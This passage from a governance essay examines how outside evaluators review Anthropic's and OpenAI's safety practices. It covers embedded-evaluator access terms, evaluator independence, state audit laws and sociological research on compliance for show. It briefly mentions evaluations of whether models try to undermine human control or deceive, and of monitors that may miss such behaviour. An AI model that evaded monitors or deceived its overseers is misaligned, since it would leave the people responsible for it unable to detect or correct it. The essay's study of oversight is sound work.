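Outside review of the Risk Reports goes deeper because the reviewers assess the company's reasoning, including whether they agree with its main claims, so they could notice means-ends decoupling. Anthropic must arrange such a review only when a model is "highly capable" and the public version of the report is significantly redacted, or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, asks for one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the first condition as a very high bar. Anthropic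 has done more than it had to. METR worked on several reviews of the reports in the year to October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Practice can therefore exceed the rules as well as fall short of them, but the company could stop the extra reviews without breaking any promise.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

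Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, and many risks depend on the procedures and norms around a model. For example, evaluators need to check whether a company's monitors cover everywhere a model runs, and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. It is also much harder to prepare for an evaluator who works alongside staff for months than for one who visits once a year.

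#### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

METR, a nonprofit, began working inside Anthropic in October. Six of its employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions, but it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. METR may publicly question the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

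Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. The consulting company Accenture is a more awkward choice because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which also pays for Accenture's evaluations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a lab while having other significant business with it.

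Six people may also be too few. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who says they can't audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. They can't check everything, but they don't have to. If each traced one decision a week, they would finish a sample of 60 in ten weeks. Provided they choose the sample themselves, that would probably be enough to find a common fault, but it could easily miss a rare one.

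#### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026). Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

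These projects deal mostly with how models behave and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors would detect that behavior. They can help find means-ends decoupling, such as when staff run a monitor faithfully but it fails to detect what it should. None of the announced projects is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its safety frameworks.

The terms also weaken interviews with staff as a check. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI selects them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Apollo can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. So if an engineer said that her team had stopped following a procedure, OpenAI would have a say in whether readers heard about it. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to attest, and OpenAI can't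 demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He approves of the evaluators but argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. That seems right, because Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still keep the promise.

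During the negotiations, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, in a post quoted by CNBC and republished in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Outsiders can't judge who is right, but the dismissals may make staff more cautious, because employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less.

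### What the law adds

The companies chose these evaluators, negotiated their access and could decline to renew the arrangements. Leading developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators in the White House accord of September 2026, but that accord is also voluntary.

Legislators could take some of these choices away from the companies. California dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, but Illinois is due to require independent audits from 2028. The usefulness of the Illinois audits will depend on who selects and pays the auditors and whether the auditors see more than documents.

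In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues set out how California could carry out SB 53. They describe the law as trusting developers to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify developers' claims. They conclude that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also see the level of detail in safety frameworks as an important early decision.

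Finding enough independent reviewers may be difficult. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before hiring it as an assessor. None of this proves bias, but evaluators who may want a job or a buyout offer from a lab have a reason to be lenient, even if they are barred from owning its shares.

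### How checking can go wrong

More checking may lead to more compliance for show. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits often examine an organization's system of control instead of the work it controls, and that organizations respond by making themselves easy to audit. They sometimes keep the audit away from the real work, so it changes nothing, and sometimes reshape the work to suit the audit, so staff do more of whatever leaves a record. For example, an engineer who has to document every alert might start dismissing them all with the same sentence.

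Power's criticism applies well to a reviewer who ticks off controls, but less to one who re-measures something. Audits that included re-measurement reduced pollution in Gujarat. An embedded evaluator who reads the original alerts falls between the two, because she sees the work but has no physical quantity, such as smokestack emissions, to re-measure.

Developers may also respond to strict enforcement by writing weaker rules. After the late evaluations it disclosed in 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Its explanation, that rushed evaluations are worse, is reasonable. But the change also made the rule much easier to follow, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a developer changed a rule to improve it or to avoid breaking it.

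Homewood and colleagues point to a clause saying Anthropic "may" ask outside experts for input, and recommend stating when it must. Reviewers could check changes to the rules as well as compliance. They could list every requirement that became weaker during the year and ask what had happened shortly before. This is fairly easy because Anthropic publishes a log of its changes. If the company had to justify each weakened requirement to someone who knew it had missed a deadline, it would gain less by rewriting the rule.

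### Changing the work or changing the rule

Once an auditor finds a gap, managers must decide what to change. If the pump test is sound but the technician has no time for it, they should free up her Monday mornings. If running the pump for ten minutes would overheat it, they should correct the manual. If the closed valve hides a blockage, both the manual and the routine need to change.

Simply ordering everyone to follow the manual can do damage. The sociologist Tim Hallett spent two years observing an American elementary school where a new principal began enforcing accountability policies that teachers had previously kept out of their classrooms. In *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), he describes the result as turmoil. Teachers lost the routines through which they had understood their work, no longer knew what to expect, and turned against the principal.

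One school can't show how often recoupling goes this way, and teachers may resist a change that is good for their pupils. Still, the case is a useful warning for an AI lab that tightens its procedures after an accident. Engineers may lose the informal habits that worked along with those that didn't. They may also stop telling the safety team about problems, which would make the next gap harder to find.

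Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey describe a less disruptive approach in *Governing the Gap* (2011), an ethnographic study of a university introducing a safety management system in its research laboratories. Some of the staff responsible for safety didn't expect the laboratories ever to match the rules exactly. They managed departures from the rules every day, keeping them within acceptable limits without trying to eliminate them. They talked openly about where practice fell short, asked questions well beyond their formal duties, put together the differing accounts of scientists, technicians and administrators, and worked out solutions that people would use.

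At the chemical plant, such a person would stop by on a Monday, notice that the technician was covering two jobs, and get someone else to run the pump that week. She might also learn about the closed valve, since she would be asking for help and not looking for someone to blame. AI labs are more like the laboratories Huising and Silbey studied than like a chemical plant, because their researchers are used to independence and the work changes faster than anyone can rewrite the manual.

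This answers much of Hallett's worry and some of Power's, because the safety staff deal with the work directly and rarely need to force a confrontation. But the study doesn't establish that these laboratories had fewer accidents. The approach also depends on particular people, who may leave, and on managers who give them enough authority. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff would have needed permission to stop an evaluation as well as a good relationship with the team running it.

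Safety staff who make small accommodations every week can also drift from written procedures. The engineers who grew used to the Nimrod's fuel leaks were close to the aircraft every day. A lab that relies on such staff should therefore have them record each departure from procedure they accept, with a reason and a review date. An outside reviewer could then trace a sample of those departures and check whether the reasons still hold.
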